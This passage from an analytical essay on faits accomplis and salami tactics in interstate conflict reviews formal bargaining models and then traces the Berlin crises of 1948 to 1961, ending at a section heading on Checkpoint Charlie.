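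Yet both would do better with a deal. If the defender handed over 39 square miles, the challenger would have 39 points instead of 38 and the defender 61 instead of 60. Both would also do better than by fighting. But to reach this deal, the challenger has to start talking, and the defender then has a strong incentive to reinforce. If reinforcing takes 3 points off the defender's total, it still ends up with at least 67, more than the 61 it would get by keeping a promise not to reinforce. The challenger could believe that promise only if reinforcing took off more than 9 points.

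Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that preventive wars and preemptive attacks share a mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in power makes promises about the future hard to trust. In the example, making the demand would cause such a shift by giving the defender time to halve the challenger's chance of winning.

The other mechanism is the challenger's uncertainty about the defender, which can turn a seizure into a war. Suppose the challenger doesn't know whether the defender would lose 10 points by fighting or only 2. The less determined defender, which would lose 10, would tolerate the seizure of up to 50 square miles, while the more determined one would tolerate only 42. Taking 42 gives the challenger a safe 40 points. Taking 50 gives it 48 points if the defender tolerates the loss and 28 if the defender fights. A challenger that is more than 60 percent sure it faces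 the less determined defender will do better on average by taking 50, but this will sometimes lead to war. The defender can't remove the uncertainty by announcing that it is determined, because either kind of defender would say so.

Tarar's article is purely theoretical, with no test against historical cases. The commitment mechanism predicts that challengers will seize territory where defenders can reinforce quickly and easily, and that they can risk negotiating where reinforcement is slow or difficult. The many seizures of remote islands may still fit this prediction, even though remote places seem hard to reinforce, because a platoon and a flagpole could be enough to change the risks on an empty island.

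Hastey extends the approach to a balance of power that changes over time. In that model, even a modest shift toward one state can lead it to seize territory if it would lose little by doing so. The declining state can anticipate this, which gives it more reason to start a war while it is still ahead. The option to seize can therefore make war more likely even in years when neither state seizes anything.

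### What remains of the bargaining model

Many political scientists explain war with the bargaining model. Lake and Wan (2025) describe this as a change of paradigm, from explaining a war by what the victor gained to treating it as a failure to bargain. Because fighting harms both sides, some settlement must exist that both would prefer to war. If a challenger has probability *p* of winning the whole prize, and fighting would do harm worth *r* to the challenger and *d* to the defender, as shares of the prize's value, both sides prefer any division that gives the challenger between *p* − *r* and *p* + *d* to war.

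The bargaining model doesn't require either state to make a threat, so Altman's criticism of threat-based accounts of crises, in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, doesn't refute the whole model. James Fearon, who did much to develop the model, also analyzed a version in which one state sets the division of territory by itself in each period, and the other must accept the new division or go to war to reverse it. In this version, seizing territory serves as the offer and tolerating the seizure counts as acceptance.

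A tolerated seizure can therefore count as a tacit bargain. In the valley example, the landing gives the challenger 40 square miles, a division that both sides prefer to war, and the defender agrees to it by not attacking. The model's central claim still holds, since the cost of war limits what the challenger can take and what the defender will tolerate. But threats and signals are no longer central to explaining how states arrive at a division. The challenger makes its threat after taking the land, when it has to persuade the defender not to retake it.

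If every crisis that ends without a war counts as a successful bargain, then no peaceful outcome could contradict the model, and the idea of a bargain becomes too broad to explain anything. The word "bargain" also suggests that the parties agree about what they have settled, and after a seizure they may not. The defender may be accepting the loss of one valley while it rearms, and the challenger may conclude that it can take the next one too. In Fearon's version, the division of territory also determines each side's odds in a later war, so a defender who tolerates one seizure may be less able to resist another.

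### Gains that nobody can seize

A state can occupy a province by force, but occupation alone can't make another government accept its ownership. Russia has held Crimea since 2014, and sending more soldiers there can't compel Ukraine to recognize it as Russian. Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967, but Egypt recognized Israel only in the 1979 peace treaty, in which Israel agreed to return the Sinai. Seizing the territory had given Israel something to trade for recognition, which it couldn't take by force.

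Support for rebels is similar. A government can bomb camps across the border or occupy the land where they stand, but the neighbor can go on sending money and rifles by another route. Turkey couldn't have ended Syria's support for the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group fighting the Turkish state, by seizing a little land. In 1998 it massed troops on the Syrian border and demanded that Syria stop sheltering the group. Syria expelled the group's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and signed an agreement to end its support.

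A state can sometimes take by force what it can't get by demanding it. When Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping in 1967 and refused a demand to reopen them, Israel captured the territory beside the straits and opened them itself, which took a war with three countries. But a challenger that wants another government to sign something, stop something or keep a promise for years needs that government's cooperation, and has to get it by coercion or by offering enough in return.

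## Why a threat that protects the whole can fail to protect each part

A government may be ready to go to war for a province but not for a single farm inside its border. A challenger that takes one farm at a time may therefore gain the whole province without any single seizure that the defender would fight over. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares this to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet in, which isn't quite going in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he moves back and forth. Soon the adults are calling to him not to swim out of sight and "wondering whatever happened to all our discipline."

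### How a commitment wears away

The child gets away with it because "in the water" has no exact meaning, and Schelling thought that most commitments have the same weakness. Governments sometimes leave them vague on purpose. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration said it might fight for Quemoy, a small island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, depending on whether an attack looked like the prelude to an assault on Taiwan itself. More often, commitments are vague because nobody can draft one that covers every case. No state will start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so even a firm promise to defend that border has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

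Below the threshold, the challenger can probe without openly defying the commitment, and any probe the defender lets pass becomes a precedent. The challenger can then claim a right of passage, or something like squatters' rights, and a defender that objects to the tenth patrol has to explain why it accepted the first nine. Soviet-bloc governments used "volunteers" in a similar way during the Cold War. They didn't quite trigger Western commitments, but those commitments looked weaker each time the West tolerated them.

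The challenger can also make its violations gradually more serious. This works best where no sharp line separates a minor violation from a major one. Breaches of a truce, for example, can grow for years without any one of them seeming to call for a response. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin this way. It sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to help with the training, then a division to calm the border after incidents it staged itself. It closes the road to West Berlin as an exercise of sovereignty, and East Germany offers to feed the city. When the Americans ask at each stage whether this is an invasion, the Soviets can plausibly say no.

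Schelling warned that salami tactics don't always work. The Soviet Union kept adding to its presence in Cuba until the United States would tolerate no more, and he suspected that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. A vague commitment can also mislead the challenger, who doesn't know which small step will provoke a response.

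### Maass's model

Even when there is no ambiguity about what the challenger has taken or whether this broke a rule, a defender may decide that the loss isn't worth a fight. Maass's formal model in *Salami Tactics* covers this case. The challenger decides whether to take a slice, and the defender then either accepts the loss or retaliates, by force or by other means such as sanctions. Maass calls the two sides the state and its rival, hence the subscripts S and R, which have different meanings in the bargaining model above.

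| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Q_S*, *Q_R* | Value of the existing situation to the challenger and to the defender |
| *i* | Influence that the slice transfers from the defender to the challenger |
| *c* | Challenger's cost of taking the slice |
| *x_S* | Further gains that the challenger expects to follow |
| *x_R* | Further losses that the defender expects to follow |
| *r* | Defender's cost of retaliating |
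| *v* | Probability that retaliation reverses the slice |
| *u* | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger, whether or not it reverses the slice |
| *p* | Probability that the defender accepts the slice |

A defender that accepts ends up with *Q_R* − *i* − *x_R*. A defender that retaliates pays *r*, and with probability 1 − *v* it loses the slice and everything that follows anyway, so it can expect *Q_R* − *r* − (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x_R*). Comparing the two, the defender does better by accepting if

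*r* > *v*(*i* + *x_R*).

The left side is the cost of retaliating, and the right side is the loss the defender can expect to prevent by retaliating. A challenger that takes less makes *i* smaller, so even a strong defender that sincerely intends to protect the whole may have no reason to respond.

The challenger ends up with *Q_S* − *c* + *i* + *x_S* if the defender accepts. If the defender retaliates, the challenger can expect *Q_S* − *c* − *u* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x_S*). It should act if the average of these, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, is more than the *Q_S* it already has. The gains *i* + *x_S* then appear with the weight *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*), which simplifies to 1 − *v*(1 − *p*), and the condition becomes

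(1 − *v*(1 − *p*))(*i* + *x_S*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

If the challenger is certain that the defender will accept, *p* is 1 and the condition becomes *i* + *x_S* > *c*. If it is certain that the defender will retaliate, *p* is 0 and the condition is (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x_S*) > *c* + *u*. A challenger may therefore go ahead even when it expects punishment, if the defender probably can't reverse the gain.

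The challenger gains from taking a slice only if it is worth more than *c* − *x_S*, and avoids retaliation only if it is worth less than *r*/*v* − *x_R*. Maass combines these limits into one condition, *r* > *v*(*c* + *x_R* − *x_S*). From this he derives five circumstances that favor salami tactics: burdensome retaliation, a low chance of reversal, an easy seizure, a defender with little fear of further losses, and a challenger with high hopes of further gains.

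The merged condition follows from the separate ones because the lower limit has to be below the upper one. But it no longer includes *i*, so it can hold for a seizure that is much too large to get away with. Each of the five circumstances also helps the challenger under the separate conditions, so Maass's list still holds. Keeping the conditions separate is still better, because the challenger chooses the size of the slice.

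### Ten slices

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and consists of ten slices worth 2 each. The defender loses 10 by retaliating, and retaliation has a 60 percent chance of working, so *r* is 10 and *v* is 0.6.

| What the defender believes it will lose by accepting | Value | Loss it can expect to prevent | Response (cost: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prize, seized at once | 20 | 12 | Retaliates |
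| The first slice only | 2 | 1.2 | Accepts |
| The first slice and the nine after it | 20 | 12 | Retaliates |
| The second slice and the eight after it | 18 | 10.8 | Retaliates |
| The third slice and the seven after it | 16 | 9.6 | Accepts |

A defender that considers each slice separately never retaliates and loses everything, while one that foresees the whole campaign has two opportunities to stop it. Once the defender has lost two slices, only 16 remains, and fighting for that isn't worthwhile even if it knows it will lose the rest.

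The example also shows why Maass's merged condition isn't sufficient. If the challenger lost 1 by taking the whole prize at once, and neither side expected anything to follow, the condition would require only that 10 be greater than 0.6. The condition would be met, but the defender would still retaliate.

The example depends most on the assumption that the defender can't recover lost slices. Retaliation over the third slice can save that slice and the later ones, but not the first two. That assumption may be realistic if the challenger has fortified or settled the slices it took. If a successful fight restored everything, each loss would give the defender more reason to fight. Even a defender that never looked ahead would then retaliate at the ninth slice, when it could win back 18 and its expected gain would be 10.8.

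The example also assumes that the defender loses 10 by retaliating, however small the slice is. This fits a defender whose only possible response is a major war. If it could evict a few soldiers and lose only 1, it would do so even for a single slice, since 1.2 is more than 1. Finally, the example assumes that the loss from retaliating and the chance of success stay the same as the defender gives up ground, and that one successful fight ends the whole campaign, which is uncommon in practice.

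A defender that never looks ahead would accept the loss of 16 in one move, so the challenger could take the whole prize in two slices instead of ten. But a real challenger doesn't know the defender's costs exactly, and smaller slices leave more room for error. They also make the challenger's aims look smaller than they are.

### Why a defender might let the first slice go

The defender should fight at the start if it can foresee the campaign, but it usually can't be sure that one is coming. If the defender in the example had to choose between fighting now and never fighting, it should fight over the first slice only if it was more than 81 percent sure that all the others would follow. For the second slice, the threshold rises to 92 percent. For the third, even certainty would not be enough. With each slice, the defender learns more about the challenger's aims but has less left to fight for.

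The challenger can make the evidence harder to interpret. In Maass's terms, it wants *x_R* to be low while its own *x_S* is high, so it has reason to describe its aims as legitimate and limited. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria as national self-determination, which gave opponents of confrontation in other governments an argument to use. Such reassurance doesn't always work, because rivals tend to assume the worst about each other.

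Britain faced a similar problem in the 1930s. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) presents Britain as a declining state that doesn't know what a rising state wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight as early as possible, before it grows weaker. If it waits, it will learn which kind of rival it faces, but it will be less able to fight.

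How long a defender should wait depends on how much it would lose by each mistake. Suppose that a challenger with limited aims stops after one slice, so a second slice proves that the challenger wants everything. If the defender waits for that proof and then fights, it does worse by 1.2 on average than if it had fought at once. If it fights at once and the challenger would have stopped, it does worse by 8.8 than if it had waited. It should therefore fight over the first slice only if it is more than 88 percent sure that the challenger wants everything. A defender that is 85 percent sure should let the first slice go, even though it has foreseen the danger and would be willing to fight.

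Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, build a two-stage game around this advantage of waiting. A challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. Committed challengers make the small attack whatever the defender threatens, then try to stop but sometimes fail. Ordinary challengers weigh the likely punishment. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, but it can secretly abandon this promise at some loss to itself.

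If all defenders are alike, a defender never gains by punishing the small attack. A large enough punishment for the second attack deters ordinary challengers just as well, and by waiting the defender avoids having to punish committed challengers that were going to stop anyway.

The result is less simple when some defenders lose less by punishing than others. If a broken promise is damaging enough, all defenders would ignore a small attack, but ordinary challengers never make one because they expect to be punished later. Under other conditions, a defender that loses little by punishing responds to the small attack to show that it is strong, while a weaker defender lets it pass. Ordinary challengers then make the small attack to find out which kind of defender they face. Early punishment prevents the larger attack but comes after the small one.

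Levine and Ohanian conclude that appeasement, meaning leaving an attack unpunished, can be a sign of strength. This overstates the result, because when all defenders ignore the small attack, ignoring it doesn't show which of them are strong. A more modest conclusion is that tolerating a small loss need not invite a larger one if the defender's promise to resist the larger one is believable. Their examples include Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, which drew little response and was followed by no larger Turkish attack, and Russia's seizure of Crimea, which was followed by a larger attack. But they infer each challenger's type from what it did later, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it.

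The model also assumes that the defender can punish the second attack as easily as the first. In the ten-slice example, waiting is safe only while enough remains to be worth fighting for. If a challenger with limited aims might want two slices rather than one, only taking a third would prove that the challenger wanted everything, and by then the defender would no longer fight.

### Reputation

A defender may also fight over a small loss because of what other governments, or the same challenger, will conclude if it doesn't. Schelling argued that American commitments depended on one another. The United States had to respond in one place so that the Soviet Union would believe it would respond in the next. To illustrate, he imagined the United States letting the Soviets have California and then attacking them in full force when they tried to take Texas. He joked that the Soviets could sue for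 breach of promise, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas.

Reputation can change the result of the ten-slice example. If fighting over the first slice improves the defender's reputation by more than 8.8, whether or not the defender wins, it should fight even if it expects no further slices to be taken. This may be why governments sometimes make great efforts to defend places of little value.

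But a defender risks its reputation mainly when others expect it to respond. California was an extreme example because nobody could doubt that the United States had promised to defend it. If a patrol strays 200 meters over a disputed line, however, the defender can say that it never promised to fight over such things, and others may well agree. When a challenger keeps each slice within the vague part of a commitment, the defender loses less reputation, as well as fewer lives, by doing nothing.

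### When each slice shifts the balance of power

Salami tactics can succeed even without uncertainty or poor foresight. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows this with the model mentioned above, in which one state repeatedly redivides a territory and the other either accepts each division or goes to war. The odds of winning a war depend on the land each state already holds. The two states know everything about each other, including what each will do next, and a war permanently eliminates one of them.

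In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. The challenger then takes a slice of the same size in every period until the defender has nothing left, and the defender never fights. The size of the slice, as a share of the whole territory, is

*k*(1 − δ)²,

where *k* is the defender's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Suppose that a war would cost as much as the whole territory yields in one period, so that *k* is 1, and that δ is 0.9. The slice is then 1 percent of the territory, and a defender that starts with half of the land disappears after fifty periods. A more patient defender lasts longer. If δ is 0.95, the slice falls to a quarter of a percent and the process takes two hundred periods.

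The defender accepts the loss of each slice because it keeps the rest of its land for another period, though it enters that period slightly weaker. The challenger takes as much as it can without making acceptance worse for the defender than fighting at once. At every step, the defender knowingly chooses a long decline over a destructive war that it may lose.

In the ten-slice example, by contrast, a defender with perfect foresight fought immediately because it counted all ten losses in full on the first day. Fearon's defender uses its land until it loses it, and gives less weight to losses further in the future. His challenger can also make the slices as small as necessary, while the example fixed their size at 2.

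How far the slicing goes depends on how much a little extra land helps in a war. If small gains greatly improve a state's odds of winning, a condition Fearon calls offense dominance, an initially weaker state eventually loses everything or nearly everything. This can happen even if the weaker state sets the division, because it may have to keep giving up land to avoid a war.

Under defense dominance, extra land improves a state's odds of winning only slightly, so the slicing stops. Suppose that equal shares of land give equal odds and that each further percent adds half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning. With *k* at 1 and δ at 0.9, the challenger stops when it holds 70 percent of the land. The defender then holds 30 percent but has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. The cost of war, spread over time, is equivalent to 10 percent of the land, so fighting is worth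 30 percent to the defender. That equals what it already holds, so it would fight rather than give up more. Each loss has made the defender more willing to resist the next because its strength has fallen more slowly than its holdings.

These results don't depend much on having one state set the division. Fearon finds broadly the same pattern under almost any bargaining procedure that lets both states choose war in each period, provided the division keeps moving in one direction. But peace does depend on the challenger being able to take very small slices, and on the odds of winning a war changing smoothly as land changes hands.

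A patient defender may fight rather than give up even the smallest slice physically possible. The challenger then leaves things as they are, or starts a war if it prefers one. A river or mountain range can also cause a war if holding the far side gives the challenger a sudden military advantage. The defender would have no reason to believe a promise from the challenger to stop once it was across.

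### What the challenger learns when the defender accepts

Accepting a slice may also encourage the challenger to take more, because it suggests that the defender is afraid of war, but the economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that this does not always follow. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) restates Tirole's result for a challenger that makes a new demand in every period without knowing how much the defender would lose by fighting. The relationship continues until the defender refuses a demand, and then it ends for good. This description also fits seizures if the defender can only tolerate them or go to war.

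Tirole found that, in his model, the challenger should make the same demand in every period, so a defender that accepts the first demand never faces a harsher one. The challenger chooses its opening demand by weighing the benefit of asking for slightly more against the risk that a few more kinds of defender would refuse. Once the defender accepts, the challenger can rule out the most defiant kinds. But those would have refused either demand, so they didn't affect the choice between the two, and ruling them out doesn't change it.

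Gieczewski then lets the defender's willingness to accept vary a little from one period to the next, perhaps because of domestic politics. The challenger can't observe this variation before making its demand. A slightly larger demand now causes a refusal only if the defender was already near its limit and is also less willing than usual in that period. If the challenger halves the increase, its gain falls by half but its risk falls by about three-quarters, so some increase is always small enough to be worth the risk. The challenger keeps raising its demands until the defender refuses, and long periods of slow escalation may alternate with sudden jumps.

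This result is clearest when the defender considers only the present period. If the defender looks ahead and the challenger can commit to a schedule of demands, eventual refusal is certain only if the defender is less patient than the challenger. If the challenger can't commit, the defender may treat even a tiny increase in demands as a sign that much larger ones are coming, and be so ready to refuse that the challenger doesn't try. Refusing would be an overreaction to the increase alone, but it can be reasonable given what the defender expects next.

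The defender's knowledge can be imperfect too. In Wolitzky (2022), *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, the defender sees only an imprecise sign of how much the challenger has taken. It may not know, for example, whether a new installation on a disputed island is civilian or military. In the most favorable outcome, it accepts the claim if the sign is below some cutoff. It can't always accept, because the challenger would then take more. So the two sides sometimes fight even though both would have preferred a slightly smaller claim that the defender could see clearly. If the typical error in what the defender sees is as large as the whole prize, the defender accepts only 38 percent of the time. Reassurances don't help, since a challenger that had taken too much would offer them too.

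Wolitzky also considers a repeated version in which a single refusal begins a permanent conflict. Over a long enough period, vagueness about the challenger's actions makes conflict almost certain in this model, whereas Schelling's vague commitments let a challenger take ground without a fight.

### Whether the slicing stops

Salami tactics end differently in these models. In Fearon's, either the defender disappears peacefully or the challenger stops at the point where the defender would fight. Tirole's challenger never escalates. In Gieczewski's main result, and in Wolitzky's version with permanent conflict, the two sides eventually fight.

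The models disagree largely because they differ on what happens when the defender accepts a step. In Fearon's model, the challenger becomes stronger but learns nothing, because it already knows how much the defender will tolerate, so it can stop just short of war every time. Gieczewski's challenger gains no military strength from acceptance, but it never knows exactly where the limit is, so it keeps running small risks until one goes wrong. Real challengers probably gain both strength and information, and no model here includes both.

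All of this work is theoretical, but the models suggest different patterns. If Fearon is right, slicing should slow or stop where captured land adds little to the challenger's military power, even if nobody fights. If uncertainty about the defender's limit drives the process, the challenger should keep taking land even when it is militarily useless, and the campaign should more often end in a war that neither side wanted.

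## Small steps and faits accomplis in the Berlin crises, 1948 to 1963

At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France divided Germany into four occupation zones and Berlin, its capital, into four sectors. Berlin lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone, so Soviet-held territory surrounded the three western sectors, known as West Berlin. In 1949 the western zones became West Germany and the Soviet zone became East Germany. Because Western governments refused to recognize East Germany, minor questions such as who could check a diplomat's passport later became important.

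Between 1948 and 1963 the Soviet Union and East Germany tried a blockade, two ultimatums, a fait accompli and many smaller encroachments in and around Berlin. Because the place and the main defender stayed the same, Berlin allows a better, though still imperfect, comparison of these methods than most conflicts do.

The Western powers had a stronger right to reach Berlin by air than by land. In November 1945 the four powers, concerned about air safety, had agreed on air corridors linking the city to Hamburg, Hanover and Frankfurt. The Western powers had no such guarantee for ground access, according to *When I go to sleep at night, I try not to think*, a history of American intelligence in Berlin. But heavy goods and military equipment moved by road, rail or canal. Allied convoys had to clear Soviet checkpoints. Fairly junior officers from each side argued there over how to interpret procedures,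 according to the National Archives' *Convoys! Allied Access to Berlin*.

The Western garrison, which numbered 10,000 to 11,000 men in August 1961, could not have defended the city. George and Smoke describe it as just large enough that the Soviets could take West Berlin quickly only by an unmistakable major attack. It worked as a tripwire against such an attack, but it offered much less protection against small steps, such as a border guard asking to see someone's papers.

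### The currency reform and the blockade

In early 1948 the Western powers were planning a West German state over Soviet objections. The Soviet representative walked out of the four-power council for Germany in March, and from 1 April Soviet officers insisted on inspecting the passengers and freight on Western military trains, which they presented as ordinary traffic control. Western commanders refused, because agreeing would have meant that their trains needed Soviet permission to run, and they briefly supplied their garrisons by air. The Soviets added more restrictions through the spring, giving explanations such as bridge repairs and technical difficulties, and so made access to Berlin harder without openly denying it.

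On 18 June the Western powers took a unilateral step of their own by announcing a new currency for their zones. A few days later, after the Soviets had ordered a new currency for all of Berlin, the Western powers extended theirs to West Berlin. Soviet leaders had reason to see the Western reform as a fait accompli, because it tied the western zones together economically without Soviet consent and left the Soviet government to choose between accepting the division of Germany and escalating. Which side was the challenger depends on which earlier state of affairs one takes as the baseline. The West was changing joint rule by the four powers, while the Soviet Union was challenging Western control of the western zones and sectors.

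On 24 June the Soviets stopped road, rail and canal traffic to West Berlin. In George and Smoke's account, the Soviets wanted to force the Western powers to choose between staying in the city and creating a West German state. According to *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (Trauschweizer 2006), General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, first called for a military response, then dropped the idea and proposed an airlift.

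The airlift meant that the Soviets would have to start any fight. An armed convoy would have had to force its way through a roadblock, whereas the Soviets could stop a cargo plane only by attacking it in an air corridor they had agreed to in 1945, which they never did. They lifted the blockade in May 1949, the same month West Germany adopted its constitution. The Western powers had kept their place in Berlin and gone ahead with the new state. The blockade also left the United States much more firmly committed to West Berlin.

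### Khrushchev's six-month deadline

By the autumn of 1958 about ten thousand East Germans were fleeing to West Berlin every month. In December 1957 NATO had decided to station missiles in Europe, including West Germany, with nuclear warheads under American control. On 10 November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, declared that it was time for East Germany to take control of access to Berlin. In a telegram reprinted by Alpha History, the American ambassador in Moscow wrote that the most likely motive was concern that East Germany was weakening while West Germany grew stronger militarily.

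On 27 November the Soviet Union sent notes to the Western governments proposing that West Berlin become a "free city," on terms that would have put it largely under East German control. The Soviets said they would give East Germany control of the access routes if negotiations did not produce an adequate agreement within six months.

Khrushchev designed the threat so that the West would have to fight first, by attacking to reopen roads that East Germany had closed. Western forces would lose to the larger Soviet forces nearby, leaving their governments to choose between accepting defeat and starting a nuclear war that Khrushchev claimed they could no longer win. In 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that talk of holding Berlin by force was a bluff. He warned that Western tanks would burn and that if the Americans wanted war, "it will be your war," as Schelling recounts in *The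 Art of Commitment*.

The Soviets never carried out the threat. Two days after sending the notes, Khrushchev suggested privately that the deadline might apply only to the start of negotiations, and his deputy Anastas Mikoyan said the same publicly in January. After months of diplomacy, the Soviets agreed to put off the main questions until a summit in 1960, which collapsed. Khrushchev issued another ultimatum when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, but he dropped its deadline that October, and neither ultimatum led the Western powers to withdraw any troops from the city.

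Khrushchev's first attempt came closer to succeeding than this suggests. According to George and Smoke, the Western governments at one point offered a significant package of concessions on Berlin. American deterrence had prevented a second blockade but not the threat of one, which Khrushchev could use at little risk to divide the allies. But he still needed the allies' agreement, and they never gave it.

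### Flags, visa stamps and trucks

While the governments exchanged notes, East German officials tried to establish their authority in smaller ways. Kempton Jenkins, an American diplomat in Berlin from 1958 to 1960, described several of them to ADST, an American diplomatic oral history project. East Berlin ran the elevated railway for the whole city, and its trains began to appear in West Berlin with East German flags. The Western authorities stopped the trains and removed the flags. Checkpoint guards tried to stamp East German visas in American passports, which would have implied that East Germany was sovereign there. The diplomats refused to hand over their passports, but officials in Washington made them hold the passports up to the car window. This was a small gain for East Germany, because its guards could now see a document that the Americans had refused to show them.

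Jenkins also recalled East German guards seizing a convoy of six American trucks on the autobahn. The soldiers stayed in their seats for hours. The American commander gave the Soviets two hours to release the trucks and had tanks loaded with live ammunition where Soviet observers could see, and the Soviets let the convoy go. Jenkins gave the interview more than thirty years later and was unreliable about dates. He dated one speech to 1959 but placed it before Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum. His account still shows how he and his colleagues understood the campaign, which he said they called "salami slicing."

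In September 1960 East Germany issued a decree that interfered with civilian travel, and the Western response was far out of proportion to it. West Germany canceled its trade agreement with the East, and the Western powers stopped issuing the permits that East Germans needed to travel to allied countries. East Germany then suspended its encroachments for about a year. American officials in Berlin remembered this the following summer, when they had to respond to a much larger step, the closing of the border between East and West Berlin.

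### What the West had promised to defend

By the summer of 1961 the Western governments had narrowed their commitment to three essential interests: the presence of their troops in West Berlin, access to it, and the freedom of its people. Kennedy affirmed this commitment in a television address on 25 July. None of these interests concerned East Berlin. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was advising Kennedy, wanted a tough response to any interference with access to West Berlin but, Trauschweizer reports, did not think entry to the Soviet sector was worth a confrontation. Narrowing the commitment probably made it more believable, but it also showed the Soviets what they could do without challenging it.

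American military planning focused on the same interests. In July Kennedy read Schelling's paper "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis," which Gavin (2026) examines in detail in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Western forces trying to relieve the city would probably lose to the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and Schelling doubted that the Soviets would believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. He argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to raise the risk of general war until the Soviets backed down, and that the message to the Soviets mattered more than the target.

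McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. Paul Nitze, a defense official, later objected that such an exchange had no natural end. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it was better to strike first on a large scale. Gavin has a similar doubt because Schelling did not make clear which side would back down or why.

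In October 1961 Kennedy approved a plan for responding to a blockade of West Berlin. The allies would first send a platoon to test the route into the city. If that failed, they would turn to an economic embargo and harassment at sea, then to attacks into East Germany by divisions, and finally to the selective use of nuclear weapons. None of these measures applied to the step East Germany had already taken in August, when it closed the border between East and West Berlin.

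### The border closure of August 1961

Early on Sunday, 13 August 1961, East German police and construction workers closed the border between East and West Berlin with barbed wire and other barriers. East Germans could no longer leave through the city. The East German government did not interfere with the Western garrison or its supply routes.

Allan Lightner, the senior diplomat at the American mission in Berlin, called the closure a "fait accompli" in a telegram the same day. The telegram appears in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*. Three days later the mission described two ways to read the closure. The Soviets might now be easier to negotiate with because they already had much of what they wanted, or they might snatch further pieces, having digested "such a big slice of salami" without hindrance. The mission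 thought the second reading was right.

It therefore wanted countermeasures that would "overshoot the mark," as the trade cancellation had in 1960. Officials in Washington were more doubtful. Bundy saw little sense in small reprisals against such a large act, especially unrelated ones. At a meeting on 15 August, senior officials agreed that the border closure was not an issue to fight over. A boycott of East Germany's Leipzig trade fair seemed trivial, while serious economic measures might lead to retaliation against access to West Berlin, which they valued more than an open border.

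Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union had achieved half of its free-city plan and that the rest would follow in time. He admitted that Western guarantees covered only West Berlin, but feared that inaction would destroy confidence in them. Kennedy replied that only war could reverse the border closure and that no Western government had ever thought it should go to war over this point.

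Kennedy sent Vice President Johnson and a battle group of about 1,500 soldiers to West Berlin. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had objected that a garrison of 12,000 or 13,000 men could do little that the existing one couldn't. Kennedy meant the reinforcement mainly to signal that the Western powers would not leave, and huge crowds in the city welcomed the troops.

The barrier went up in stages. John Ausland, a member of the American government's Berlin Task Force, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, watched reactions for six days before he began building the Wall on 19 August. By Ausland's account, Ulbricht cut the crossing points from twelve to seven four days later. A stronger response in the first week might have kept the barrier to barbed wire, but it would probably not have reopened the border, because East Germany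 could not go on losing its people.

### Was the Wall a slice?

Historians disagree about whether the Wall was one step in a salami tactic, as officials did from the beginning. On 14 August the West German foreign minister and the French ambassador suspected that the Soviets were testing how the West would react if they imposed the free-city plan gradually. The American and British ambassadors thought that the refugees had forced Ulbricht to act. All four agreed that the result was the same whatever the motive, and that the Western reaction would affect what the Soviets did next.

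The strongest reasons to doubt that the Wall was a salami slice are that it stood on the Soviet side of the line and kept East Germans in. A CIA officer later recalled Kennedy telling his advisers that "our writ does not run in East Berlin." Bundy reported that the diplomat George Kennan and the columnist Joseph Alsop both thought the Soviets had always had the power to close the border and were bound to use it eventually. Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected the closure to make a settlement easier.

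The Wall may even have been a Soviet retreat. If the Soviets had expected to control West Berlin soon, they would have had less need to fence it off, since taking it would also have closed the escape route for East Germans.

But the Western powers did lose something, because they had always claimed a share of responsibility for the whole city. Brandt protested that the Soviets were forcing them out of that role. The Wall was therefore a fait accompli, but it was a slice only if further gains of the same kind followed. The Soviets did keep up the pressure, as the mission had predicted, but they never took any part of West Berlin, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline two months after the Wall went up. On this evidence the Wall looks more like a substitute for taking West Berlin than a step toward it. Khrushchev may not have known which it would be when he approved it.

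Khrushchev's ultimatums failed and the Wall stood, as one would expect if taking something is easier than demanding it. The ultimatums required the Western governments to sign an agreement or give up their position, while the Wall required them only to do nothing. But Khrushchev also demanded much more than he took, and his ultimatums, unlike the Wall, threatened interests that the West had promised to defend. An unannounced seizure of West Berlin might well have led to war, while the West might have tolerated a border closure that the Soviets announced in advance, although thousands more refugees would have left before it took effect.

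A fairer comparison would be with small steps against rights that the Western powers were actively exercising. The next two years provided several.

### Passports and tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

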